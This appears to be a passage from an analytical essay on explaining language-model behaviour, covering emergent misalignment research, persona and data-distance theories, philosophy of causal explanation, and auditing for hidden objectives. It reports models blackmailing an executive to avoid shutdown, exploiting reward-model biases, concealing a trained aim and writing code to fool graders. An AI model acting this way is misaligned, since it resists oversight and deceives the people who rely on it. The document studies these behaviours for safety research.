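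One strict version of this idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. Suppose that the initial odds are 1 to 999 that the Assistant is malicious rather than well-meaning. A malicious programmer puts a flaw in half of all answers, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake in 5 per cent. After *n* flawed answers,

odds of malice = (1/999) × (0.5/0.05)ⁿ

The odds are about even after three flawed answers and 1,000 to 1 after six. If the user asks for the flaws, both characters supply them, so the examples don't change the odds. This matches the original control result.

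With these numbers, a correct answer divides the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. In a mixture of good and bad code, malice therefore becomes more likely only if more than about 22 per cent of the answers are flawed. Wang and colleagues found such a threshold, with misalignment appearing when somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent of the examples were bad. The numbers in this example are invented, so the close match is a coincidence. The toxic persona feature became more active even with only 5 per cent bad examples, when by this calculation the odds of malice should have fallen. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

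Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the broader theory explains. The model might have goals that don't belong to any character. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude prefers and one that it avoids. Claude continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. The pretrained model showed no such preference on average. Since Claude was writing the user's words, the Assistant's character is not an obvious explanation. The researchers don't consider such observations conclusive.

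They also worry that researchers may find features from pretraining easier to interpret than features that later training creates, which would make the evidence look too favourable. Anthropic's summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that the theory may become less accurate as developers do more training after pretraining.

Some results from Dubiński and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the theory. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They wanted the odd answers to look like a response to the instruction, so that the model wouldn't give them without it. This mostly worked without a system prompt, but the models often called themselves Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If fine-tuning taught the model which character fits the instructions, the opposite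 instruction should have prevented this. Similarly, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code under an instruction to be evil became misaligned again when told "You write secure code". In both cases, the wording of the prompt seems to have mattered more than its meaning.

### Why some questions and not others?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation centred on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for evilness. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset,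 compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, so the correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker.

Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that the format of the training data matters too, but it may not be evidence against the persona account, because rewriting can change what an answer implies about its author. For example, a dangerous medical rule inside a computer function could be an ordinary bug.

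Li and colleagues also question whether misalignment has a single internal direction. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. When they instructed the original models to be evil, distance no longer consistently predicted which answers would be worst. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona.

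This is a good argument against the idea that a persona takes over equally in every conversation. It is weaker against Wang and colleagues' account, because they had already found that different datasets strengthen different features. Distance also can't explain why the answers become evil, since good training examples might spread to nearby prompts in the same way.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) treat behaviour as a function of the training process, the prior model and the data. To study the prior model, they recorded its activations on each test question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless the answer would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 22 to 52 per cent of the variation between questions (an R² of 0.22 to 0.52). Some of that predictive power may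 come from the subject of the question, since some questions invite harmful answers more than others.

To study the role of the data, Zhang and colleagues compared test prompts with training prompts. The more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning changed both. This relationship was strong in a middle layer and much weaker in the last one. It supports the idea that a prompt's resemblance to the training prompts affects whether the new behaviour spreads to it.

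In one experiment, a model was trained on risky financial advice several times, with the learning rate rising and falling differently each time, to find a run that learned the bad advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On question sets large enough to give reliable results, no run scored more than about 5 points out of 100 better than a run with a higher training loss. The schedules may all have led to the same solution, or to different solutions with the same problem.

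That fits a result from Anna Soligo and co-workers, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that fine-tuning reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. If so, an inductive bias helps explain why the misbehaviour spreads. But the schedule experiment covered only one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues also examined only one layer at a time and used only LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Full fine-tuning might give different results.

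### Which explanations really disagree?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from researchers answering different questions.

| Question | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|
| Why did unrequested insecure code have this effect when requested insecure code largely didn't? | The requests change what the answers imply about the assistant |
| Why does the fine-tuned model give villainous answers when the original didn't? | Features for villains, sarcasm or provocation are more active |
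| Why did the model learn more than a habit of writing bad code? | Pretraining linked such code to malicious characters, and a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one |
| Why does the model misbehave on this question and not on that one? | This question is closer to the training data |

Persona features and persona selection are compatible explanations, because the features could be how a model represents its characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports combining them, since it identifies persona directions before any misaligned model exists and then tests them by intervention. The distance explanation is compatible with both if fine-tuning makes these features more active on prompts that resemble the training data. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse existing characters because that is simpler than learning new behaviour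 from scratch, which also fits the explanation that a general solution is easy to learn.

The dispute is over whether the spread of misbehaviour depends more on the meaning of the examples or on their resemblance to other prompts. The original control doesn't settle this, because adding a purpose to a request changes both. A better experiment would use four datasets, combining answers that do or don't imply malice with prompts that are close to or far from the test questions. Researchers would fine-tune the same model on each, with several seeds. If persona selection is right, implied malice should affect the spread even when the prompts are equally close to the test questions. The answers should also be equally long, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure misaligned models almost instantly.

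Testing whether the spread depends on persona features requires intervening during training. Researchers could hold the features at their original level while training the model on insecure code. If the model learned to write insecure code but behaved well elsewhere, the features would be necessary for the spread. If it still became broadly misaligned, misbehaviour must be able to spread without a change in those features.

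*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers one such route, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve its original questionnaire answers for various characters. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, a general collapse would not be needed to explain emergent misalignment.

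## Do explanations from data and from mechanism compete?

Several explanations of emergent misalignment are compatible because they answer different questions. Explanations from data and from mechanism may not be compatible in general, because there is a serious argument that a full account of the mechanism leaves nothing for the training data to explain.

If we know a model's weights and its input, learning what it trained on can't improve our prediction of its output:

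P(output | weights, input, data) = P(output | weights, input)

Philosophers say that the weights and the input *screen off* the data from the output, meaning that once the weights and input are fixed, the data makes no further difference. If one model were trained on the whole internet and another had identical weights typed in by hand, the two would behave identically given the same input. It can therefore seem that the weights fully explain the model's behavior and that training is only how the weights came about.

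The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended the principle that no event has more than one "complete and independent" explanation, which seems to support this argument. In *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1989), he asks whether we can explain why someone climbed a ladder both by physiology and by the person's goals and beliefs. Norman Malcolm had argued in 1968 that we can't. Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, traces Kim's principle to a preference for simplicity. If the physiological event was enough to produce the climbing, the person would have climbed whatever else was true, so we don't need anything else to explain it. Someone could similarly argue that the weights and the prompt completely explain why ChatGPT was likely to write "goblin", and that we should drop OpenAI's reward from the explanation.

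### Why the training data still matter

The screening-off argument would rule out far more than explanations from training data. A language model computes in layers, so if we know all the activations after layer 20 and the weights of the later layers, knowing the activations in layer 10 doesn't improve our prediction of the next token either. By the same reasoning, the "Texas" features in Claude would not help explain why it said "Austin", because later activations screen them off. Only the last step of the calculation would explain anything. The argument would also mean that a gunshot doesn't explain a death, because the wound was enough to cause it.

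A cause can make a large difference even if it doesn't improve our predictions once we know its effects. Suppose that 90 per cent of training runs with the goblin reward produce a goblin circuit, compared with 10 per cent of runs without it. Models with the circuit mention goblins in 30 per cent of answers, and models without it in 1 per cent. Once we know whether a model has the circuit, knowing about the reward doesn't help us predict how often the model mentions goblins. But adding the reward raises the average rate of goblin mentions from 3.9 to 27.1 per cent. Woodward's interventionist test concerns this difference. In the test, we hold other causes fixed but let the weights change, because the reward has its effect by changing them.

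The equation also holds only for the complete weights. Researchers who have found one circuit know a small part of the mechanism, and they may learn about the rest from the data. For example, someone who found a goblin feature and then learned that the reward favoured creatures in general would have good reason to look for gremlins too.

Kim's principle doesn't rule out the explanation from data either, because it excludes only independent explanations. The reward made goblins more likely by changing the weights, so the two explanations describe different parts of one chain. As Moore notes, the original principle allowed any number of explanations that depend on the complete one. Kim's companion principle about causes doesn't rule out the reward either, because it applies only to causes "occurring at any given time" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal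 Exclusion Problem*), and OpenAI gave the reward long before anyone typed the prompt.

Moore proposes a stronger principle that would exclude dependent explanations as well. He reasons that when one cause is sufficient, no other is necessary, so if a physical account of sleep is complete, we don't also need to say that the person was tired. This may be right about tiredness, if tiredness and the state of the brain are assumed to act at the same moment. But the reasoning doesn't work for an earlier cause that produced the sufficient one. The weights were sufficient to produce the goblins, but without the reward, the model would probably have had different weights.

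Even the original principle is controversial. Gibb argues in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion* that it depends on an implausible view of what makes two explanations distinct, and that a far weaker principle can replace it. A simpler problem is that an explanation can fully answer one question and be useless for another. With the full weights of GPT-5.4, we could calculate how likely it is to say "goblin" on any prompt, but we couldn't explain why OpenAI ended up with those weights.

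### How something arose and how it works

Scientists had to separate such questions long before language models existed. Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which trace how something came about, from constitutive ones, which describe what makes it up. Carl Craver later applied the distinction to neuroscience. *The spine problem*, a paper about small protrusions on nerve cells, gives a tipped lantern as part of the etiological explanation of a fire. The binding of chemical messengers to receptors is part of the constitutive explanation of how a signal passes between nerve cells.

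An explanation from data is etiological, meaning that it traces the causes that led to what it explains. An explanation from mechanism is constitutive when it concerns an ability, because it describes what the ability consists in. A model's ability to copy text, for example, consists largely in having attention heads that work together in a certain way. But when a circuit explains a single reply, the explanation is etiological too, because Claude's path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" is a sequence of causes leading to an event. That sequence takes a fraction of a second rather than months of training.

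Baumgartner and Casini (2025) make clear in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the idea of constitution is disputed. One difficulty is that nobody can change a whole without changing any of its parts, so Woodward's test for causes doesn't apply directly to constitution.

Biologists more often use a distinction that Ernst Mayr made famous. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began to fly south on the night of 25 August. He listed four "equally legitimate" causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species had evolved a genetic makeup that makes it respond to the right signals. The days had become short enough to make it ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air arrived that day. Day length and cold are proximate causes, which explain how the bird's body produced the behaviour.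 The need for food and the evolved genetic makeup are ultimate causes, which explain why the species has such a body.

For a chatbot, the prompt corresponds to the cold air, the circuits to the bird's physiology, and the training data to its evolutionary history. Mayr thought many heated arguments in biology arose because one person was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate causes, and they hadn't noticed. Some arguments about chatbots probably arise the same way.

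The comparison is inexact because a model's training also resembles learning within one lifetime. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* quotes Mayr as saying that ultimate causes entered the system over "many thousands of generations of natural selection", which would exclude anything an individual animal learns. But *Behavior analysis and behavioral neuroscience* counts conditioning during an animal's life as an ultimate cause, because it also explains why the animal has the mechanism it has. Training data are ultimate causes in this broader sense.

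Mayr also pointed out that "why?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?" Natural selection often explains both, since a trait may have spread because of what it does for the animal. Training data always help explain how a model's habit arose, but the habit may serve no purpose.

In 1963 the zoologist Niko Tinbergen divided these questions further. He thought a full explanation of an animal's behaviour should cover its mechanism, its development in the individual, its evolution and its function.

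| Tinbergen's question | A bird's song | ChatGPT's goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which nerve cells and hormones produce it? | Which components make "goblin" more likely? |
| Development | How did this bird come to sing it? | How did training build those components? |
| Evolution | How did the song change from ancestral species to this one? | What did this version take over from earlier ones? |
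| Function | How does singing help the bird to survive or reproduce? | What did mentioning goblins achieve in training? |

This scheme fits models better than Mayr's because it treats an individual's development as a separate question. But it still groups the training data with the training dynamics, although the same data can produce different models with different seeds. Function is the hardest question to transfer to models, because what the developers intended, what they rewarded and what the reward incidentally strengthened can all differ. Goblins tended to appear in high-scoring answers, so we might say that their function was to earn reward. But if the reward favoured playfulness and the goblins merely came with it, they were a by-product, like the redness of blood. Another candidate for the function is the nerdy personality that OpenAI wanted.

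### When a model trains on its own answers

The most important criticism of Mayr concerns cases where the behaviour affects its own later causes. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, accept that his distinction works for migration. A bird's journey south doesn't change the seasons, so biologists can treat the environment as an outside cause. In their diagram of Mayr's view, earlier causes add no information about the trait once the present genes and environment are known, much as the training data adds none about a model's behaviour once the weights and the input are known.

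Peahens' preferences favour long tails in peacocks, but the variation in tails also influences which preferences evolve. Earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil affects how natural selection acts on the organs that control their water balance. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal causation. They conclude that an ultimate explanation of such traits must include processes that Mayr would have called proximate.

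Reinforcement learning has this structure, because a model trains on answers it wrote itself. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that an answer mentions a goblin. A model that starts with odds of 1 to 999 will mention goblins in about half of its answers after ten rounds, while a model that starts with odds of 1 to 999,999 will mention them in only 0.1 per cent. The reward is the same, so to explain the difference we have to describe what each model already tended to write.

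The mechanism inside one version of a model can also shape the data used to train a later version. If OpenAI is right that goblin-filled answers ended up among later fine-tuning examples, then a circuit in an earlier version is part of the data explanation for GPT-5.5, because explaining why those examples contained goblins requires explaining how the earlier model worked.

*Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* replies to Laland and colleagues that reciprocal causation presupposes Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. Mechanism influences environment, which then influences mechanism, so we can still tell the two apart at each step. That is right, and it holds for AI models too. At any step of training, we can distinguish the weights, the answers the model produced with them, and the update that the answers and rewards caused.

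The reply also suggests that ultimate explanations can leave out the mechanisms, even though these shaped the conditions for evolution. This is much less convincing for reinforcement learning, as the odds example shows. The two kinds of explanation are still distinct, but in such cases nobody can complete the data explanation without studying the mechanism. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* sides with the critics, but it also accepts that Mayr's two kinds of cause answer different questions and objects only to his strict separation of them.

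### Triggers and wiring

In 1988 the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause in a way that lets an explanation include the prompt. A triggering cause starts a process, as turning a key starts a car. A structuring cause sets up that process, as wiring the ignition to the engine lets the key start the car. Dretske describes a structuring cause as "what caused C to cause M rather than something else", where C is an event inside the system and M is the resulting movement.

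For a chatbot, the prompt is the trigger and training supplies the structure. The circuit is the wiring that training put in place, so it is neither of these causes. Dretske's distinction therefore separates two things that come before the mechanism. It also explains why asking about the trigger and asking about the wiring can both sound like asking why the model said "goblin".

A prompt can be a structuring cause as well as a triggering one. A system prompt that forbids mentioning goblins changes how the model will respond to every later message in the conversation, so it works as a temporary structuring cause. In-context learning is an even clearer case, because the earlier examples in a prompt set up the pattern and the last word triggers its use.

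*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) summarises another objection to Dretske. Critics said he showed why one type of state causes one type of movement, when they wanted to know what a state's meaning contributes to a particular movement. Explanations from data have a similar limit, because they explain a model's habits better than they explain a single reply.

In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) use Dretske's distinction to criticise their own field, neuroscience. Neuroscientists can now switch particular nerve cells on and off with light. If switching them on reliably produces a behaviour and switching them off prevents it, they often conclude that they have found its cause. Potter and Mitchell consider these cells "only ever a very small part of the story". They argue that the cells have this effect only because of how the rest of the brain responds to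 them. Evolution and learning produced those responses, so a complete explanation has to include the animal's history.

The first half of this argument applies well to language models. Strengthening the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misbehave only because of how later layers respond to that feature. Steering a model with a feature doesn't explain why the feature has that effect, or why fine-tuning made it more active.

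The step from there to history is weaker, because how the rest of the system responds is a fact about the present, whatever produced it. In a brain, that response depends on a vast number of connections that nobody can measure completely, so the history may be the best available guide, whereas in a language model it depends on weights that anyone with the file can read. We need the history to explain why the system has this structure, but someone who only wants to know how the structure produces the behaviour could in principle do without it. Potter and Mitchell also argue that, because of random noise in the brain, the small-scale details don't determine what happens next. That argument doesn't apply to models either, since the calculation before sampling is, for practical purposes, deterministic.

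### "It is only imitating stories"

Explanations of a model's behaviour can still conflict. Two claims about the mechanism can conflict, and so can two claims about the data, such as that Claude's blackmail came mainly from fiction or mainly from badly chosen rewards. A conflict between a data explanation and a mechanism explanation usually appears when someone uses evidence about one to draw a conclusion about the other.

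Evidence that stories in the training data caused a model's behaviour is not enough to show that nothing inside the model works towards a goal. People often combine these two claims when they say that a model which blackmails an executive to avoid being shut down is "only imitating stories", and therefore isn't pursuing a goal. The word "only" adds the second claim to the first.

Training on stories could produce at least two mechanisms. It might build a circuit that recognises a familiar plot and continues it in the usual way, so that a threatened AI and a compromising secret lead to blackmail whatever the other circumstances. Or it might build something that represents the coming shutdown, compares how various actions would affect it, and favours those that prevent it. Training could reward either, because predicting a story about a clever schemer can require working out what would serve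 the schemer's purpose. The second mechanism would still select actions for their effect on the shutdown, even though it was learned from stories.

Conversely, finding a circuit in Claude that compares the consequences of its actions would not show that the circuit came from reinforcement learning. A behavior's origin can still be evidence about its mechanism, since rewarding a model for succeeding at long tasks seems more likely to build goal-directed mechanisms than training it on short, formulaic plots. But removing the stories and retraining the model would only show whether the stories were a cause of the blackmail. If the blackmail disappeared, both mechanisms would remain possible.

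Researchers could find out which mechanism a model has by separately varying how much a scenario resembles a story and whether blackmail would work. Some versions would include the usual dramatic hints in the emails, while others would present the same facts among routine paperwork. In half of each set, the executive could stop the shutdown, and in the other half he could not. A model that was continuing a plot should respond mainly to the hints. A model that was trying to avoid shutdown should stop blackmailing the executive when he had no power to prevent it, and should switch to another method if one became available.

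The second pattern would be evidence of a mechanism sensitive to consequences, but it wouldn't settle whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing, because a model that plays a schemer well will also choose effective schemes. Researchers could repeat the experiment with different names, personalities and formats. The goal would seem to depend on the character if the model avoided shutdown only as certain characters, whereas avoiding it as all of them, including those with no reason to care about being shut down, would suggest something more general. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more under another name, which points towards the first possibility, though that finding comes from a different scenario and changing a name can change other things.

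Researchers could also search inside the model for activations that represent whether blackmail would prevent the shutdown, then overwrite them with values from a scenario where it wouldn't. If the model stopped choosing blackmail and otherwise behaved normally, its choice would depend on the expected result. If overwriting features for villains or fiction had a larger effect, the model would more likely be imitating a plot. "It is imitating a story" and "it is pursuing a goal" could also both be partly true.

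A related argument is that a model can't pursue goals because it only predicts the next word. This resembles Malcolm's argument about the ladder, and the reply is similar. If the model does pursue a goal, it does so through the calculations that produce its words, so the explanation from goals depends on the one from calculations. Both explanations could then be correct, even under Kim's original principle. Whether a particular model has goals still depends on which calculations it performs.

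### Can one cause be the main one?

Even when both the data and the mechanism are causes, people want to know which matters more. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose between causes, and not all of these ways address the same question.

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough to bring about the effect and no irrelevant detail. His example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so it is better to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. Saying that it pecked because the triangle was coloured would be too general, since the pigeon would have ignored blue.

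By this standard, a complete list of GPT-5.4's weights is a poor explanation of its goblins, since many other settings of the weights would have produced the same habit. Potter and Mitchell make a similar point about brains, where a nerve cell may respond to the rate of incoming signals but not to their exact timing. Data explanations can be too detailed as well. Particular LaTeX files affected when induction heads formed, but repeated text in general is a more proportional explanation of why they formed at all. We can use proportionality to decide how detailed an account of the data or the mechanism should be, but not to choose between the two, because either kind of account can be too detailed, too general or about right.

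James Woodward, in a 2010 paper on causation in biology, discussed two further properties of causes. One is stability. A causal relationship is stable if it would continue to hold under many different background conditions. For example, a letter of recommendation might get someone a job in a new city, where she meets her husband. Their grandchildren would not exist without the letter, but the relationship is unstable because many small changes would have broken it. A random seed is an unstable cause in this sense. Yang and Park found with their models of cities that starting weights that did well with one data order had no special advantage with others.

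The other property is specificity. A cause is specific if many different changes to it would produce many different effects. On a radio, the tuning dial is a more specific cause of what we hear than the power switch. If the dial selects one of eight stations, knowing its position lets us answer three yes-or-no questions about the sound (log₂ 8 = 3), while knowing the switch's position lets us answer only one. If OpenAI had rewarded metaphors about robots, the model would presumably have talked about robots, so the choice of reward is fairly specific. Whether reinforcement learning is run at all is a less specific cause, more like the power switch.

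Stability and specificity can favour different causes. Pretraining on a huge body of text is a very stable cause of a model's ability to write about goblins, because it produces that ability under almost any conditions, but it does little to explain which creature will become a habit. The reward is a more specific cause, but its effect might not have spread beyond the Nerdy personality in another training run. Calling either one the main cause without naming the standard will lead to needless disagreement.

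In 2007, Kenneth Waters proposed a criterion based on what actually varies. Many genes are necessary for a fruit fly to have red eyes. But if the flies in a laboratory differ in only one of those genes, that gene explains why some have red eyes and others purple. Waters calls it the actual difference maker in that population. The other genes are only potential difference makers, because they could have varied but didn't.

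The same idea applies to training runs. Suppose researchers train 50 models on each of two datasets, and some behaviour appears in 45 of the models trained on dataset A and 5 of those trained on dataset B. If each model scores 1 when it shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The averages for the two datasets are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 from the overall average, so the variance between datasets is 0.4² = 0.16. The data therefore account for 0.16/0.25, or 64 per cent, of the variance. The remaining 36 per cent comes from differences between runs on the same data, such as the random seed.

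That percentage depends on how many models trained on each dataset, even if the datasets have exactly the same effects.

| Runs on A | Runs on B | Runs that show the behaviour | Variance that the data account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 64% |
| 90 | 10 | 82 | 39% |
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 0% |

When every model trains on A, the data account for none of the variance, because they don't vary. But switching a run from B to A still raises the probability of the behaviour from 10 to 90 per cent, so the data do affect it.

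We also can't use such percentages to divide the credit between the data and the mechanism. Suppose that, in the first case, a circuit appears in exactly the 50 models that show the behaviour. The circuit then accounts for 100 per cent of the variance, and the data still account for 64 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the data act through the circuit, so we count 64 per cent of the variance twice.

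Waters's criterion helps explain why different researchers name different main causes. Someone who compares one model's replies to different prompts will notice differences in activations, because the training data are the same for every reply. A developer who compares two versions of ChatGPT will notice the changes in data and rewards. Both can be right about the cases they compare.

The criterion can also miss an important cause that nobody has varied. The 16 models in Anthropic's blackmail tests presumably all trained on web text that included stories about dangerous AI. If the amount was about the same for each model, those stories can't explain why some models blackmailed the executive more often than others, but they might still be a large part of why any model did. Tice and colleagues varied the amount by filtering most writing about AI out of one model's pretraining text, and that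 model chose misaligned actions less often.

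## Which explanations help predict a model's behaviour?

Explanations from data and from mechanism can both be right but not equally useful. One way to compare them is by how well they help people predict what a model will do. In 2023 Yanda Chen and co-workers proposed such a test, called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation is good by this test if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs.

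Running a model is usually the most reliable way to predict its behaviour, and it requires no explanation. But nobody can try every prompt that users will type, and a model with a hidden aim might behave well in every test its developers think of. Explanations can help in these cases. It helps to separate three tasks, because an explanation that is useful for one may be useless for another.

| Task | What data could offer | What mechanism could offer | What training dynamics could offer |
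|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer to a changed prompt | Which habits to expect, but rarely whether this change matters | Whether the answer depends on the part that changed | Very little, since the weights stay the same |
| Predict behaviour in a new kind of situation | What training covered and left out | Whether the same components would be active there | Which of several solutions training tends to reach |
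| Uncover a hidden aim | Texts that state the aim, or rewards that encouraged it | Concepts that the model's answers never mention | The stage of training at which the aim appeared |

### Will this edit change the answer?

When a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain some animation code, it misstated the range of a function. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. After an investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

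*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, describes an automated pipeline called CHIVE that collected thousands of such cases. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviours. For each one it tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A judge model then scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

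Many of the explanations are probably wrong in part, so Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits. They wrote claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

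Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The three tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations), and a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words).

The score was the chance that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Opus scored 0.814 with only the conversation and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having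 Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising how the predictor used the tools.

The tools' output usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the conversation.

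Some of the autoencoder's output was misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc", copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, the predictor had traced the name to the default and leaned towards the right answer.

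These tools read activations without changing them, so they share the weakness that Millière and Buckner point out in probes. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because either would nearly amount to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Their result therefore doesn't show that circuits are useless for this task.

In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an unusual choice in a short story. Before releasing its models, Anthropic uses these tools to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Such behaviour may have clearer internal representations. Karvonen and colleagues still find the result discouraging for cases that are harder to check, and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

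Training worked better than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 about its own. They then tested the models on a different kind of question, in which a user asked who was in the wrong in a dispute and gave an opinion. Each model had to say whether its answer would have changed without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The larger model got better at ranking the cases, but it still said yes in only 11 per cent of those where the opinion had changed its answer.

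Both models also improved on new CHIVE cases, including some from a different source of conversations, and ended up about as good as Opus. The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection, because when Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The models may just have learned which kinds of edit tend to matter, which doesn't require being able to explain any particular answer.

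### What will the model do in a new kind of situation?

A model's earlier behaviour is a good guide to how it will respond to a slightly edited prompt, since most of the prompt is unchanged, but it may not be a good guide in a new kind of situation. Knowing the data isn't always enough, since McCoy and colleagues' models were trained on the same data but differed widely on unfamiliar questions. Knowing a circuit may not be enough either, if another circuit explains the familiar cases equally well. Intuition has also been unreliable. For example, experts failed to anticipate emergent misalignment.

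An experiment at Anthropic shows how much the right explanation can help. When developers train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, they often score its responses with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models. According to these documents, reward models have 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the Claude model to exploit 47 of the biases, leaving examples of the other five out of this training.

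The model exploited the other five biases too, which we would expect if it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour, but not if it had learned only 47 separate habits. It also acted on new biases described in a news article in the prompt, and did so more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Training on the documents alone had hardly any such effect, and models trained without them showed much less of it. A data explanation therefore has to include both the documents and the later training to predict what the model does.

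So a description of a model's aim can predict its behaviour in situations that training never covered. But Marks and colleagues had designed the model to have this aim, and they still called it surprising that the model exploited the five biases it hadn't been trained to exploit. With an ordinary chatbot, someone would first have to work out whether it had an aim and, if so, what it was.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted at most about half of the variation in how harmfully a model later answered different questions. Wang and Murfet correctly predicted how extra training data would change small models' answers on unfamiliar bracket sequences, but only partly for the right reasons. Researchers developed their explanations of emergent misalignment and Claude's blackmail after seeing the behaviour. A stricter test would be to write down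 an explanation's predictions for several new situations before running the model, then compare their accuracy with that of forecasts from people who know only its past behaviour.

### Can auditors uncover a hidden aim?

Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its aim, then challenged four teams to discover that aim. The teams knew nothing about how the model had acquired its odd habits. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habits to reward-model biases that the model had learned about, and list more than 90 per cent of those biases. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the biases.

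| Team | Access | Time | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 hours | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 hours | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights (not used) and training data | 6 hours | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 14 hours | Over 70 | Failed |

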